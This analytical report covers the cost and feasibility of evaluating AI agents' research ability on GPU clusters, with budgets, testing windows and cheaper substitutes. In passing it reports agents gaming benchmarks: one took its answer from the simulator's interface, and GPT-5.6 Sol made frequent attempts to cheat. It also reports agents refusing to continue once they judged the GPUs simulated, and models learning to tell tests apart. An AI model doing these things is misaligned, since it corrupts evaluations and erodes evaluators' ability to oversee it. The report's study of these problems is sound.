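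Across 148 runs by eight models, the agents used 52% of their GPU time for work needed for the answer and 22% for unnecessary work. The GPUs were idle for the other 26%. The typical run took 1.44 times as long as the careful schedule, and about a quarter of the runs took at least twice as long.

Pakhomov and colleagues tried 28 designs for realistic tasks and kept nine where waste persisted after simple fixes, so these percentages don't estimate how much agents waste in general. They dropped 12 designs because agents wasted too little on them. The careful schedules also used information the agents lacked, such as how long some jobs would take. Each job used one GPU, so the results provide little evidence about agents that manage a training job across 32 nodes.

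Evidence from real hardware is mixed. Pakhomov and colleagues cite a 104-hour campaign by Zhou and colleagues in which GPUs were idle, waiting for their agents, for under 1% of GPU-hours. People waste GPU time too. In a company cluster that Jeon and colleagues studied in 2019, successful jobs spent on average 62% of their GPU time after coming within 0.1% of their best training result.

If agents wasted 48% of the GPU time in the 256-GPU example, the waste would cost about $22,000 a run and $1.06 million over the 48 runs. In one ComputeWise run, Opus 5.5 left all its GPUs idle for two hours between rounds of training. The same lapse on 256 H100s would cost $1,280.

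Simple instructions didn't solve the problem. When Pakhomov and colleagues told two Claude models to keep every GPU busy, the GPUs almost never sat idle while a job was waiting, but the share of time spent on unneeded work rose from 21% to 26%. A more elaborate scaffold removed 82% of the extra time across five models, though its developers had tuned it on the same nine tasks. In this scaffold, the agent writes a plan that explains what each job is for, a program starts and stops the jobs, and the agent judges the results.

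An evaluator could use such a scaffold to save GPU time, but the score would then partly reflect the scaffold. A test of research should measure the ability to decide which experiments to run and when to stop them. If the evaluator has paid for a fixed block of GPU time in advance, the scaffold may save nothing unless another run is ready to use the freed machines.

### Runs that last for days or weeks

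Agents can now work on one task for hours or days, so testing them on such tasks takes that long too. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, told a conference panel that models would soon be able to "work for weeks or indefinitely". According to The Information, he also said that evaluating a model could eventually take longer than training it. Extra GPUs let an evaluator repeat a test many times in parallel, but they don't shorten a run in which each experiment depends on the previous result.

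If each run in the 256-GPU example lasted three weeks instead of three days, it would cost $322,560, and 48 runs would cost $15.5 million. Even with 12,288 GPUs, enough to do all 48 runs at once, the runs alone would take three weeks, so a model released after two weeks would come out before the test finished. At the rates above, each run would also have between two and five interruptions, and the agent would have to recover from them.

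Stopping early is cheaper, but TasteVal found late gains in newer models, so a three-day test might not give the same ranking as a three-week one.

The human baseline also becomes hard to arrange. An agent that works around the clock for three weeks puts in 504 hours, more than 12 working weeks for a person. Sixteen human attempts of that length would take almost four years of expert labour and cost about $960,000 in pay. An evaluator could instead give people the same three calendar weeks, but at 40 hours a week they would work only about a quarter as long as the agent. Either way, the evaluator has to find experts who can leave their jobs for weeks.

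Someone also has to read the records of what the agents did. The manual check of 50 runs in *INFERENCEBENCH* covered at most 100 hours of agent activity. The 48 runs in the example would produce 3,456 hours, at least 34 times as much. A model can do most of the reading, but it can miss violations, as the judge in *INFERENCEBENCH* did. A tester who looked only at the answers would have misread four runs in ComputeWise. In one, the agent got its answer from the simulator's interface instead of from its experiments, and in the other three it refused to go on after concluding that the GPUs were simulated.

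Waiting for costs to fall is risky. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* (Cottier, 2025), a talk given in May 2025, estimated that thorough and timely evaluation of new models might cost millions of dollars a year. It also found that the price of running a model at a given level of performance falls 9-fold to 900-fold a year. A capability that is expensive to test today may therefore soon be cheap for anyone to use, and by then an evaluator who waited would be too late to warn anyone. For a test on a cluster, waiting would cut the token bill, but tokens are under a tenth of the cost. Most of the rest is GPU time, and its price has been rising.

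## Cheaper substitutes and what they stop measuring

An evaluator who can't pay millions of dollars for a cluster test can run a cheaper one. Each cheaper test leaves something out, such as some of the tasks, the training runs or the cluster itself, and doesn't measure whatever depends on the missing part.

### Running fewer items

Cutting items saves the most on tests made of fixed questions. HELM, a collection of language-model tests that Stanford released in 2022, cost roughly $100,000 to run on 30 models. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, Perlitz and colleagues found that evaluators could cut the compute by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank the models in nearly the same order. The tinyBenchmarks project cut MMLU, a set of 14,000 exam-style questions, to 100 questions with an error of about 2%. These cuts work because nearly every model gets the easiest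 questions right and the hardest ones wrong, so a small set in between provides most of the information about how models differ.

Agent tests shrink much less. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, studied eight agent benchmarks with 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations, and proposed testing new agents only on tasks with a past pass rate between 30% and 70%. This removes 44% to 70% of the tasks and mostly preserves the ranking. If all tasks cost the same, it cuts the cost of a test by a factor of 1.8 to 3.3 (1/0.56 to 1/0.30), close to the factor of 2 to 3.5 given in *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*. The remaining tasks are still long and expensive, and their results vary from run to run.

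Ndzomga's method preserves rankings but not absolute scores, which became hard to predict when the scaffold changed. Rankings alone can't show whether a model has crossed a safety threshold like Anthropic's, which depends on whether its models could replace its researchers. The method also drops tasks that fewer than 30% of earlier agents passed, so an evaluator could miss that a new model can solve them.

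Training-in-the-loop tests offer almost no savings of this kind because they have so few tasks. Cutting TasteVal's eight tasks by 44% to 70% would leave two to four, and most of its uncertainty already comes from having so few. The Well, a benchmark for models that simulate physical systems, is also hard to shrink. Testing one model design takes 16 datasets × 5 learning rates (the size of the steps in training) = 80 training runs of 12 hours, or 960 H100-hours. Trying fewer learning rates could mean judging the design by a badly tuned model, and dropping datasets would leave it untested on those kinds of physics.

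### Scoring code without running it

PaperBench Code-Dev is a variant of PaperBench that skips running the code. A judge model only reads what the agent wrote, which halves the agent's costs and cuts grading costs by 85%.

Little of that saving is GPU time, since even the full version uses very little. On a cluster, the same shortcut would save nearly the whole cost of a run, because GPUs make up about nine-tenths of that cost in the 256-GPU example.

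But the judge can't tell whether the code works. *EXP-Bench*, which Kon, Liu and colleagues published in 2025, contains 461 research tasks from 51 AI papers. Leading agents at the time scored 20% to 35% on separate parts, such as the design or the correctness of the code, but produced a complete experiment that ran successfully in only 0.5% of cases. An evaluator who looked only at the code would have missed most of those failures.

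Newer agents are much better at getting code to run, so the gap is probably smaller now on one GPU. It may still be large on a cluster, where even Lablup's experienced operators usually failed to start training by hand. Code-only scoring also ends before there are any results, so it can't test whether an agent draws the right conclusion or chooses a sensible next experiment.

### Computing results once and looking them up

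When a research problem involves choosing from a fixed list of options, an evaluator can try every option once and record the results for later tests to look up. NAS-Bench-101, from 2019, does this for neural architecture search, the automated search for good neural-network designs. Ying and colleagues trained each design in advance and recorded its accuracy and training time, so a search method can look up these results instead of training the networks.

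Building the table took over 100 years of computing on a TPU, Google's own AI chip, or more than 876,000 chip-hours (100 × 8,760). That is about as many as the agent's 48 runs in the 256-GPU example, though on older and slower chips. Without the table, each run of a search method would have taken between 1 and more than 100 GPU-hours. If a TPU-hour and a GPU-hour counted the same, the table would have saved as much compute as it took to build after about 8,800 runs at 100 GPU-hours each. The big advantage for evaluators is that only one group has to supply the compute.

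An agent tested this way can only choose among options that someone has already tried. ComputeWise, the benchmark of GPU waste, also replays recorded training jobs. If an agent edits a script so that it no longer matches a recorded job, the simulator runs the new version on an ordinary processor or rejects it, so the agent usually can't find out whether a new idea works. Pakhomov and colleagues also had trouble finding recordings. They looked at more than 40 public sources and used four, with 698 runs in total. Recordings of large cluster experiments would have to come mostly from the developers.

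Recorded results can also be used to test how well a model predicts what an experiment will show. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models the descriptions of 1,173 experiments from TasteVal runs, along with the earlier scores in each run, and asked them to predict the next score. Models have closed about half the gap between simply repeating the last score and the best accuracy that random variation allows. This test needs only tokens, and good predictions would let researchers skip some experiments. But the model doesn't choose the experiments, and someone had to pay for the original runs.

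### Small experiments on one GPU

TasteVal and many other outside tests use a single GPU instead of a cluster, on the assumption that skill with one GPU carries over to many. One reason to doubt this is that 40 hours on one GPU and one hour on 40 GPUs cost the same but allow different kinds of research.

Suppose an agent wants the highest learning rate at which training stays stable. Each experiment takes one GPU-hour and shows whether one value is too high. With one GPU, the agent can test the middle of the range, discard half of it, and repeat. After n experiments the remaining range is 1/2ⁿ of the original, so five hours narrow it to 1/32. With many GPUs and only one hour, the agent has to pick all its values in advance. Then n evenly spaced values narrow the range to 1/(n + 1), so matching the five sequential experiments takes 31 GPUs.

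Other problems don't benefit from running experiments one after another. Testing 40 unrelated ideas takes 40 hours on one GPU and one hour on 40 GPUs, with the same results. A training run that needs 2,000 GPU-hours would take 12 weeks on one GPU but about eight hours on 256, if the work divides perfectly. A 40-hour test on one GPU can't include a run that large.

Jaffe and Sherburn say their compute multiplier covers only sequential research. An agent with a multiplier of 2 couldn't necessarily manage with half as many GPUs on a cluster. Parallel research takes the somewhat different skill of designing a batch of experiments that will be useful together before any results arrive. Fable 5.1 tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment, while the human experts usually changed one thing at a time. Bundling delays the next decision much more on one GPU than on a cluster, so TasteVal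 may understate how well such a model would do with more machines.

One outside test uses considerably more hardware. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs by 18 models on the nanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model more efficiently. Each run had eight H200s, a newer version of the H100, for up to eight days, or 1,536 GPU-hours, compared with TasteVal's 40. But eight GPUs fit in one server, so the agents still didn't have to manage a network of machines.

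### Emulating a cluster in software

Software can imitate a cluster the evaluator doesn't have. Pakhomov and colleagues describe three such emulators, which run or record a real program and work out how long it would take on GPUs. Revati moves a virtual clock forward while the program runs. Phantora measures small pieces of the calculation on one real GPU and uses those times to advance a clock for each process. Maya records the operations a program sends to the GPU and simulates their timing afterwards.

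These tools could help test whether an agent can make a training job faster. But they don't do the program's calculations, so they can't produce a meaningful loss, the number that shows how well a model is learning. An agent that needs the loss to choose its next experiment can't use them for that. Clusters are expensive because of these calculations, so an emulator that did them all wouldn't save money.

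ComputeWise avoids this problem by replaying recorded results, though only for jobs on one GPU. This saves the cost of the GPUs but no time, because the replay runs at the original speed. An emulator of a larger cluster would contain only the faults its builders thought to include. They would probably have left out Lablup's eight-hour data-loading stall, since small-scale tests had missed it.

Agents may also behave differently if they notice the imitation, as did the three that refused to continue with ComputeWise. In November 2026 work published in METR's *Notes*, Girit, Hariharan and Shor found that recent models are getting better at telling alignment tests from capability tests, often because the environment looks fake.

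### A few deep case studies

Evaluators can also run a handful of agents on real research questions and have experts judge the results in detail. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, call their version a shadow evaluation. They gave agents the main questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the agents' papers.

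Kirgis and colleagues preferred this to ordinary peer review, which is unreliable. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and report only the ones that are accepted.

One question was whether researchers can control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights, the numbers it learns in training. The other was how to detect that a model for tabular data has become less accurate on new data. The main agent was Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in an open-source scaffold called OpenClaw. For each question, it had $3,000 for tokens, a separate GPU budget, internet access and six days, including a one-day extension. The original authors helped set the budgets, based on what they thought each question needed.

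Before the runs, twelve collaborators forecast the results. They gave a median probability of 30% that a paper would earn at least a weak accept. They gave 60% to a more moderate success, such as impressing the reviewers without producing an acceptable paper. Nine of eleven expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't fix.

The authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had used small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets and drawn conclusions that the evidence didn't support. The tabular-data agent tried a few signals, found none that worked, and concluded that no such signal existed, which a reviewer called a "proof by example" fallacy. The reviewers did find a few minor results interesting.

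The forecasters were wrong about the engineering. The agents fixed GPU problems, ran hundreds of experiments and solved every technical obstacle except a bug in OpenClaw, which the team patched. Earlier attempts had often failed at this stage. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) reported that three of its four attempts at autonomous research failed during implementation or evaluation. The setups differ too much for a direct comparison, but the agents' main weakness seems to have moved from making experiments work to choosing good ones.

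The agents also gave up on ideas too early. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both asked other AI models to review their drafts, and their reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats.

The original researchers used far more GPU-hours for training than the agents did. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that this affected the verdicts, because both agents left more than half of their token budgets unspent and the reviewers objected mainly to the choice of experiments and data. This argument is good for these two runs but weaker for the rerun of the tabular-data question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which spent its $3,000 in just over two days and had little left when it began testing its solution at a larger scale. That agent also failed to make a new contribution, though it did find real data.

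Five runs, including two pilots, cost at most $15,000 in tokens, plus GPU time and days of expert work. That is cheap, but two questions are too few to show a trend or give a reliable success rate. Nobody attempted the questions under the agents' limits. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach. The core team disclosed that some of its members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. It released the reviews, and the logs for one of the two questions, so others can check its interpretation.

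### Do small tests suffice?

Whether outsiders need a cluster depends partly on how much research happens at small scale. Denain and Wu found that final training runs take up only a minority of developers' research compute, and researchers can try many ideas on small models first. But Denain and Wu couldn't tell how large the remaining experiments were, and counting experiments can be misleading. If a developer runs 1,000 experiments on 8 GPUs each and 10 on 2,000 GPUs each, all for the same time, 99% of the experiments are small, but the 10 large ones use 71% of the compute (20,000 of 28,000 GPUs).

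Supporters of small tests can also cite the trend that TasteVal found on one H100. That trend would carry over to clusters if agents improved at the same rate at both scales, even if they weren't equally good at both. Jaffe and Sherburn assume equal rates when they use their trend in forecasts. If an agent's multiplier on a cluster were always a fifth of its multiplier on one GPU, the cluster multiplier would lag by log₂5 = 2.3 doublings, or about seven months at one doubling every three months. But if the cluster multiplier doubled only every 14 months, as TasteVal's did before December 2025, it would grow 1.8-fold in a year while the one-GPU multiplier grew 16-fold.

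A little evidence suggests that the rate holds when tasks become more realistic in another way. Hiding the scoring method roughly halved Opus 5.0's multiplier and cut the older Opus 4.5's to 40% of its normal value. Since both fell by a similar proportion, the change seems to have lowered the level without slowing the trend. But this comparison covered only two models on four tasks, with very wide uncertainty intervals, and it tested unclear goals rather than larger hardware.

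Small tests also let researchers compare agents with many people. Wijk, Lin and colleagues collected 71 eight-hour attempts from 61 experts for RE-Bench. If each attempt had used 256 GPUs for 72 hours, the GPU time alone would have cost $3.3 million. Developers use small tests too. According to Prime Intellect, Anthropic has an internal test in which agents optimize a model on a machine without GPUs, and OpenAI has used a nanoGPT speedrun on one H100 for less than a day. But developers can also watch agents do real research on their clusters, so they rely less on small tests than outsiders do.

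The case for large tests is that some important skills appear only at scale. Lablup's data-loading stall is good evidence that new problems appear at scale, but weaker evidence that solving them takes a new skill. People solved it by comparing measurements and finding a pattern, which is ordinary debugging that agents also do on small machines. For example, one agent in Kirgis and colleagues' study worked out why four rented GPU machines kept crashing.

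It is harder to test cheaply whether an agent can judge which small results will hold up in a large model. A researcher may try ten ideas on small models and then have to choose one for an expensive run. TasteVal bases its final score on work at the same scale as the experiments, so the agent never has to make that choice. Mistakes also cost little on one GPU, so a careless agent could do fairly well on a small test but be very expensive to use on a cluster.

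Small tests are therefore more convincing when agents fail them than when they pass. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested chose poor data and gave up on good ideas too soon, and a larger cluster wouldn't have fixed either problem. But Opus 5.5 has already beaten the best human attempts on TasteVal, so that test can no longer rule out that such a model would be good at research on a cluster.

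An AI agent that fails a test of research judgement on a few GPUs may still be dangerous. A developer with enough GPUs could let agents with mediocre judgement try thousands of variations on a problem with a clear score, such as training speed. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research rather than this kind of search. If most of it is search, a small test of judgement could miss the automation that matters most.

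Evaluators could check whether the trend carries over by giving an older and a newer model the same kinds of tasks on one GPU and on 64. At the prices and 72-hour limit used earlier, 48 runs of each model at each scale would cost about $2 million in total. The comparison wouldn't need a new human baseline, because it is between the models. But two models would give only a rough estimate of the rate, and the evaluators would need tasks that make good use of 64 GPUs and still work on one.

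## The compute that universities and independent evaluators have

Few outside evaluators could afford to run the 256-GPU test, which costs $2.2 million in GPU time per model. METR and the UK AI Security Institute have enough money to do so. The US government's testing centre could pay for about four such tests a year if it did nothing else, and a university group usually couldn't pay for one.

### University groups

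University researchers mostly share their GPUs. Jobs wait in a queue until enough machines are free, and cluster administrators usually limit how long a job may run. If the limit were 24 hours, a 72-hour run would have to queue three times, and an agent's progress per day would partly reflect how busy the cluster was.

A group with its own server avoids the queue but has far too little compute. One run in the 256-GPU example uses 18,432 H100-hours, which would occupy a server with eight H100s for 96 days. The 48 runs for one model would take more than 12 years.

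Some academic groups depend on donated compute. For *FrontierCS 2*, Mang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built 48 computer-science tasks, nearly all by deleting a paper's contribution from its published code, and asked 12 agents to write a better replacement. Most of the team work at universities such as UC Berkeley and Princeton. They thank the cloud-computing company Modal for compute, and the nonprofit Laude Institute and the data company Scale AI for compute credits.

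Even with this help, each agent attempted each task only once, for at most five hours. If each of the 576 attempts had used one GPU for all five hours, the total before grading would have been 2,880 GPU-hours, less than a sixth of one run in the 256-GPU example. The best agent, Opus 5.5, passed 58% of its attempts, but the confidence intervals are too wide to distinguish agents unless their abilities differ greatly.

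A research grant wouldn't fill the gap. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which funds work on making AI systems behave as people intend, had about £27 million for some 60 projects in February 2026, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. That is at most £450,000 (about $600,000) each on average, and it normally has to cover researchers' pay too. A group that spent all of it on H100s at $2.50 an hour would get 13 of the 48 runs.

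Universities still budget as if testing a model cost little compared with training it. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that universities don't set aside research compute for the repeated runs that a reliable evaluation needs. One run of GAIA, a test of general-purpose agents, has cost as much as $2,829, which can be more than a graduate student's annual travel budget. A group that can afford to adapt a model with 7 billion parameters may therefore be unable to afford the standard tests.

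### Nonprofits and companies

METR's income has risen quickly. It received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024 (CNBC, 2026), and METR's *Updates* reports about $71 million in new commitments in the six months to August 2026. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because donors may pay a commitment over several years. In October 2024, for instance, *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (METR, 2024) announced about $17 million from a single fundraising programme, more than all the contributions METR recorded that year.

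The $71 million also has to pay for studies of autonomous AI, risk assessments, tests of monitoring systems and incident investigations. METR asked for about $5 million for each main line of work in 2026 in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025). A first cluster test, estimated earlier at $3.68 million, would have used nearly three quarters of one of those budgets.

METR takes no money from AI companies but uses "significant free tokens" from them. METR says Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI are among the companies that have supplied tokens for its risk assessments.

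Free tokens make a small test much cheaper but hardly change the price of a large one. A TasteVal run with Opus 5.5 costs $282, of which about $182 is for tokens, so free tokens for every model involved would cut the bill by nearly two thirds. In the 256-GPU example, tokens cost $0.23 million out of $3.68 million, so free tokens would save only 6%. An evaluator with free tokens but no free GPUs has a financial reason to choose tests that need few GPUs.

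Another evaluator, Epoch AI, also has new funding. Its *Funders* page lists $22.7 million in general support from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in October 2026 and a separate $600,000 for compute in July. The compute grant would pay for running TasteVal on 44 models, or for 13 runs on 256 H100s.

Commercial evaluators can also raise money from investors. Vals AI, which tests models on industry-specific tasks, announced a $40 million funding round in August and grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026. LMArena, which ranks models by user preferences, raised $150 million in January, and its paying customers include AI developers, according to LMArena (2026). Neither company needs a training cluster for its main business, so their growth does little to expand testing of AI research ability.

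### Government institutes

According to Mint's opinion column *AI oversight*, the UK AI Security Institute received £240 million from the government in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million. The column puts the budget of the institute's US equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, at $10 million a year.

The British government promised the institute another £120 million in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* gives the sum as $161 million. At the exchange rate implied by those two figures, the institute's £66 million a year is about $89 million, nearly nine times the US figure. These budgets have to cover salaries, tokens, GPUs and tests in other fields, such as cybersecurity.

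Developers also donate to government work. The same UK budget included up to £200 million in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic for a new biosecurity initiative, alongside £165 million of public money, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026). An evaluator that received a similar donation to test AI research ability would still have to find its own GPUs.

### What the money would buy

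Testing 20 models in a year, the number that TasteVal covered, would cost $44 million (20 × $2.2 million) in GPU time for the agents. The table compares this with the sums above.

| Evaluator or grant | Money | GPU time for one model ($2.2 million) | GPU time for 20 models ($44 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average Alignment Project grant | At most $0.6 million in total | 3.7 times the grant | 73 times the grant |
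| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | $10 million a year | 22% | 4.4 times the budget |
| Epoch AI, general support of October 2026 | $22.7 million in total | 10% | 1.9 times the grant |
| METR, commitments of 2026 | $71 million in total | 3% | 62% |
| UK AI Security Institute | About $89 million a year | 2.5% | 50% |

Adding the human baseline, spare machines, tokens and engineers raises the total for 20 models to about $54 million, if one baseline serves all of them. At the higher AWS price of $5.97 per H100-hour, the total is about $120 million, more than METR's commitments or a year of the UK institute's budget.

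Testing one new model a year from each of four leading developers, instead of 20 models, would cost about $12 million at $2.50 per H100-hour. That is a sixth of METR's commitments and 13% of the UK institute's annual budget, but more than the US centre's entire budget.

### Engineers, reservations and security

Even a well-funded evaluator may need time to find people to run a cluster. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said the organisation struggled to hire enough researchers despite substantial funding, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. METR then had about 35 employees and advertised salaries of up to $503,000.

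In a forum post asking for donations (*ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*), Barnes wrote that fundraising limited METR's recruiting to some degree because pay at AI companies was rising so fast. Paying fifty people METR's top advertised salary would cost $25 million a year.

Universities face the same competition for staff. About 70% of people with new AI doctorates went into industry in 2020, compared with 21% in 2004, according to research by Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson cited in *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*. Anyone who can keep 32 nodes training for three days is also useful to an AI developer, which can offer higher pay and bigger machines.

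Between March and June 2026, METR hired some of its infrastructure contractors full-time and released Hawk, its software for running evaluations at large scale in the cloud, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). Hawk should help an evaluator run many agents at once. Keeping one training job running across 32 nodes, which gave Lablup's operators a lot of trouble, is a different problem.

Reserving GPUs is also awkward for an evaluator. Renting 256 H100s for a year at $2.50 an hour each would cost $5.6 million, which METR could afford. In that year, the cluster could complete about 121 three-day runs one after another, enough to test two and a half models at 48 runs each. But it would finish only four runs in a two-week testing window, so the evaluator would still need to rent short, prepaid blocks. Donated credits often expire, so they are harder to save for a model release whose date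 keeps moving.

Security adds to the cost. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models, and attackers later probed its publicly accessible systems. After investigating with outside security consultants, METR (2026) believes that the attackers reached no sensitive information. An evaluator with its own cluster and early access to unreleased models would have much more to protect.

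### Who controls the resources

An evaluator may have enough compute for a test without controlling the compute. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework for describing such arrangements, called PAAI for power, access, adequacy and independence.

Power consists of design authority, which is control over what to test and how to score it, and infrastructure authority, which is control over the compute, data, funding and model access that the test needs. Access covers the terms on which others provide these resources, such as how long access lasts and whether the evaluator can renew it. Adequacy is whether the test is rigorous enough and suits the setting where people will use the model. An evaluator is independent if it can choose what to test, publish the results and continue testing without anyone else's approval.

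The framework counts a philanthropic grant as the evaluator's own resource, because the evaluator controls it for as long as the funding lasts. It counts credits from a provider only partly, because the provider can withdraw them. By this rule, METR controls what it buys with its $71 million but not its free tokens. Mang and colleagues only partly controlled the compute behind *FrontierCS 2*.

Adan and colleagues applied the framework to 12 African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. In four, outsiders controlled the infrastructure and most or all of the design. One was a fetal ultrasound study led from Barcelona that used scans from hospitals in five African countries. It ran on a single consumer graphics card, so a lack of hardware can't explain why the hospitals had no part in the analysis.

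In another five projects, African researchers designed the work but didn't control any infrastructure. IrokoBench, a test of language models in African languages, relied on five short-term sources of compute, each requiring a separate application. Two of the five projects were reviews and ran no models.

In the remaining three, African teams had both design authority and at least some control of the infrastructure. Sunbird AI, in Uganda, used about 20 grant-funded GPU-hours to study how much data speech recognition needs. A 256-GPU cluster would use that in under five minutes. Lelapa AI, in South Africa, had eight A100s through free Microsoft credits. Adan and colleagues rated Sunbird's independence high and Lelapa's only partial, so control of the compute mattered more to the rating than the amount.

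Across the 12 projects, design authority alone never produced more than partial independence. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this follows partly from their definitions, which count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence. The sample is also small and comes from public documents, which may leave out what some participants did.

An international network of government AI safety institutes ran three joint tests in 2024 and 2025. The institutes that led each test also ran the models. Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing for the 2025 test of agents, but the published reports credit a lead institute with running them. Canada has no documented role in running models either, so national income can't fully explain which institutes ran them. It's unclear whether either country wanted to. The automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili,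 and the Kenyan staff who could have spotted errors in Kiswahili didn't control the scoring software.

None of these projects tested AI research ability or needed a cluster, so they are only indirect evidence about tests that do. The closest parallel is donated compute. A provider that lends an evaluator 256 GPUs for one test can refuse to for the next, and the evaluator then can't measure whether newer models have improved. All 12 projects depended on resources with an end date. None combined dedicated compute, a permanent team and a mandate lasting several years, which is roughly what tracking a trend in AI research ability would take. Funding is unsettled even for well-funded evaluators in rich countries. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that there is "no settled system for funding independent evaluation", CNBC reports.

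### Whether the obstacle is money or priorities

Funding rose sharply in 2026, so the absence of cluster tests may reflect evaluators' choices. METR could pay for a $12 million four-model programme, and its chief executive has said that money doesn't limit METR.

METR also has good reasons to spend the money elsewhere. In the spring of 2026, one of its researchers spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing the systems that watch the company's AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. At METR's top advertised salary, three weeks of work costs about $29,000, less than 1% of the cost of a first cluster test. METR also continues to test capabilities. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured the research-related abilities of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and concluded that these abilities were getting harder to measure. An organisation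 with fewer than 50 staff may reasonably decide it can learn more from many cheap studies than from one expensive test.

But most of the new money is very recent. METR announced its commitments in August 2026, and the UK institute's extra funding and Epoch AI's largest grant came in October. Before first running a cluster test, an evaluator has to design the tasks, recruit experts, reserve machines and rehearse. The lack of published cluster tests by December 2026 is therefore weak evidence that evaluators prefer other work. The evidence will be much stronger if the richest evaluators still haven't run one by the end of 2027.

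The objection applies to only a few organisations in any case. Testing four models a year would cost the US centre more than its whole budget. A university group would need about six average Alignment Project grants to pay the full cost of testing one model.

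## Access limits that money does not remove

An evaluator who could rent any number of GPUs would still depend on the developer for the model, the time to test it, and any material that makes the tasks resemble the developer's own research. Developers provide these voluntarily. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators "have to stay on their good side". He blames this dependence for short testing windows and limited access.

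### Getting the strongest model

A developer's staff can use a new model before anyone outside can, so any effect it has on the speed of research starts before release. METR warned in January 2025 that a model can be dangerous before release, and that testing it just before release is therefore not an adequate way to manage risk. Apollo Research's chief executive has since given the same warning.

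METR (2026) faced this problem when it evaluated whether using Opus 5.5 would now dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. Running the model on test tasks provides evidence on the first question but little on the second, which is about work that Anthropic had already finished.

Developers also keep some models from the public. In April 2026 Anthropic was restricting its Mythos model to US organisations and the UK AI Security Institute, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Anthropic had reason to be cautious because Mythos was very good at cyberattacks, but a university outside the US could not have bought access to test it.

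Outside testers who use public models, as Kinniment and colleagues did in November 2026, measure an older level of ability than internal models have. If TasteVal's recent trend holds and compute multipliers keep doubling every three months, an internal model three months ahead of the public one would have about twice its multiplier.

Developers have shared internal models when they wanted to. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a pilot study, including the raw chains of thought (the reasoning the models write before answering). The pilot studied the risk that agents inside these companies might act against the companies' wishes and didn't test research ability, but it shows that four competing developers could agree to such access in the same month.

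### Testing windows

In the 256-GPU example, one cluster would need 144 days to finish the 48 runs for one model. Evaluators usually get one to three weeks. The blogger miclchen compiled most of the windows below from developers' and evaluators' reports, using an AI model and some spot checks, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. The window for Opus 5.5 comes from METR. The last two columns show how many three-day runs one cluster could finish in each window, and how many clusters it would take to finish the whole test in that time.

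| Model | Evaluator | Window | Runs per cluster | Clusters for 48 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | METR | About a week | 2 | 24 |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days | 2 | 24 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks | 7 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research | Less than a week | At most 2 | At least 24 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | 2 weeks | 4 | 12 |
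| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days | 2 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days | 1 | 48 |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio, for biology tests | 8 days | 2 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | METR | 10 business days | 4 | 12 |

The columns are based on clusters that are ready in the first hour and never fail, and they include no time for the evaluator to check the results afterwards. Leaving out that time is unrealistic. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated the model's attempts to cheat, which were more frequent than for any public model it had tested with the same scaffold.

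Some testers told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks for testing. In the table, the UK institute's window shrank from eight days for Opus 4.5 to three working days for Opus 4.6, but METR had longer with Opus 5.5 than with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. miclchen lists only disclosed windows, so the list can't show whether windows are getting shorter in general.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations. In those four weeks, one cluster could complete nine runs, so the example would need six clusters, or 1,536 GPUs. GPT-5 is the only model in the table with documented pre-release access that long. METR received it on 10 July 2025, 20 business days before its release on 7 August.

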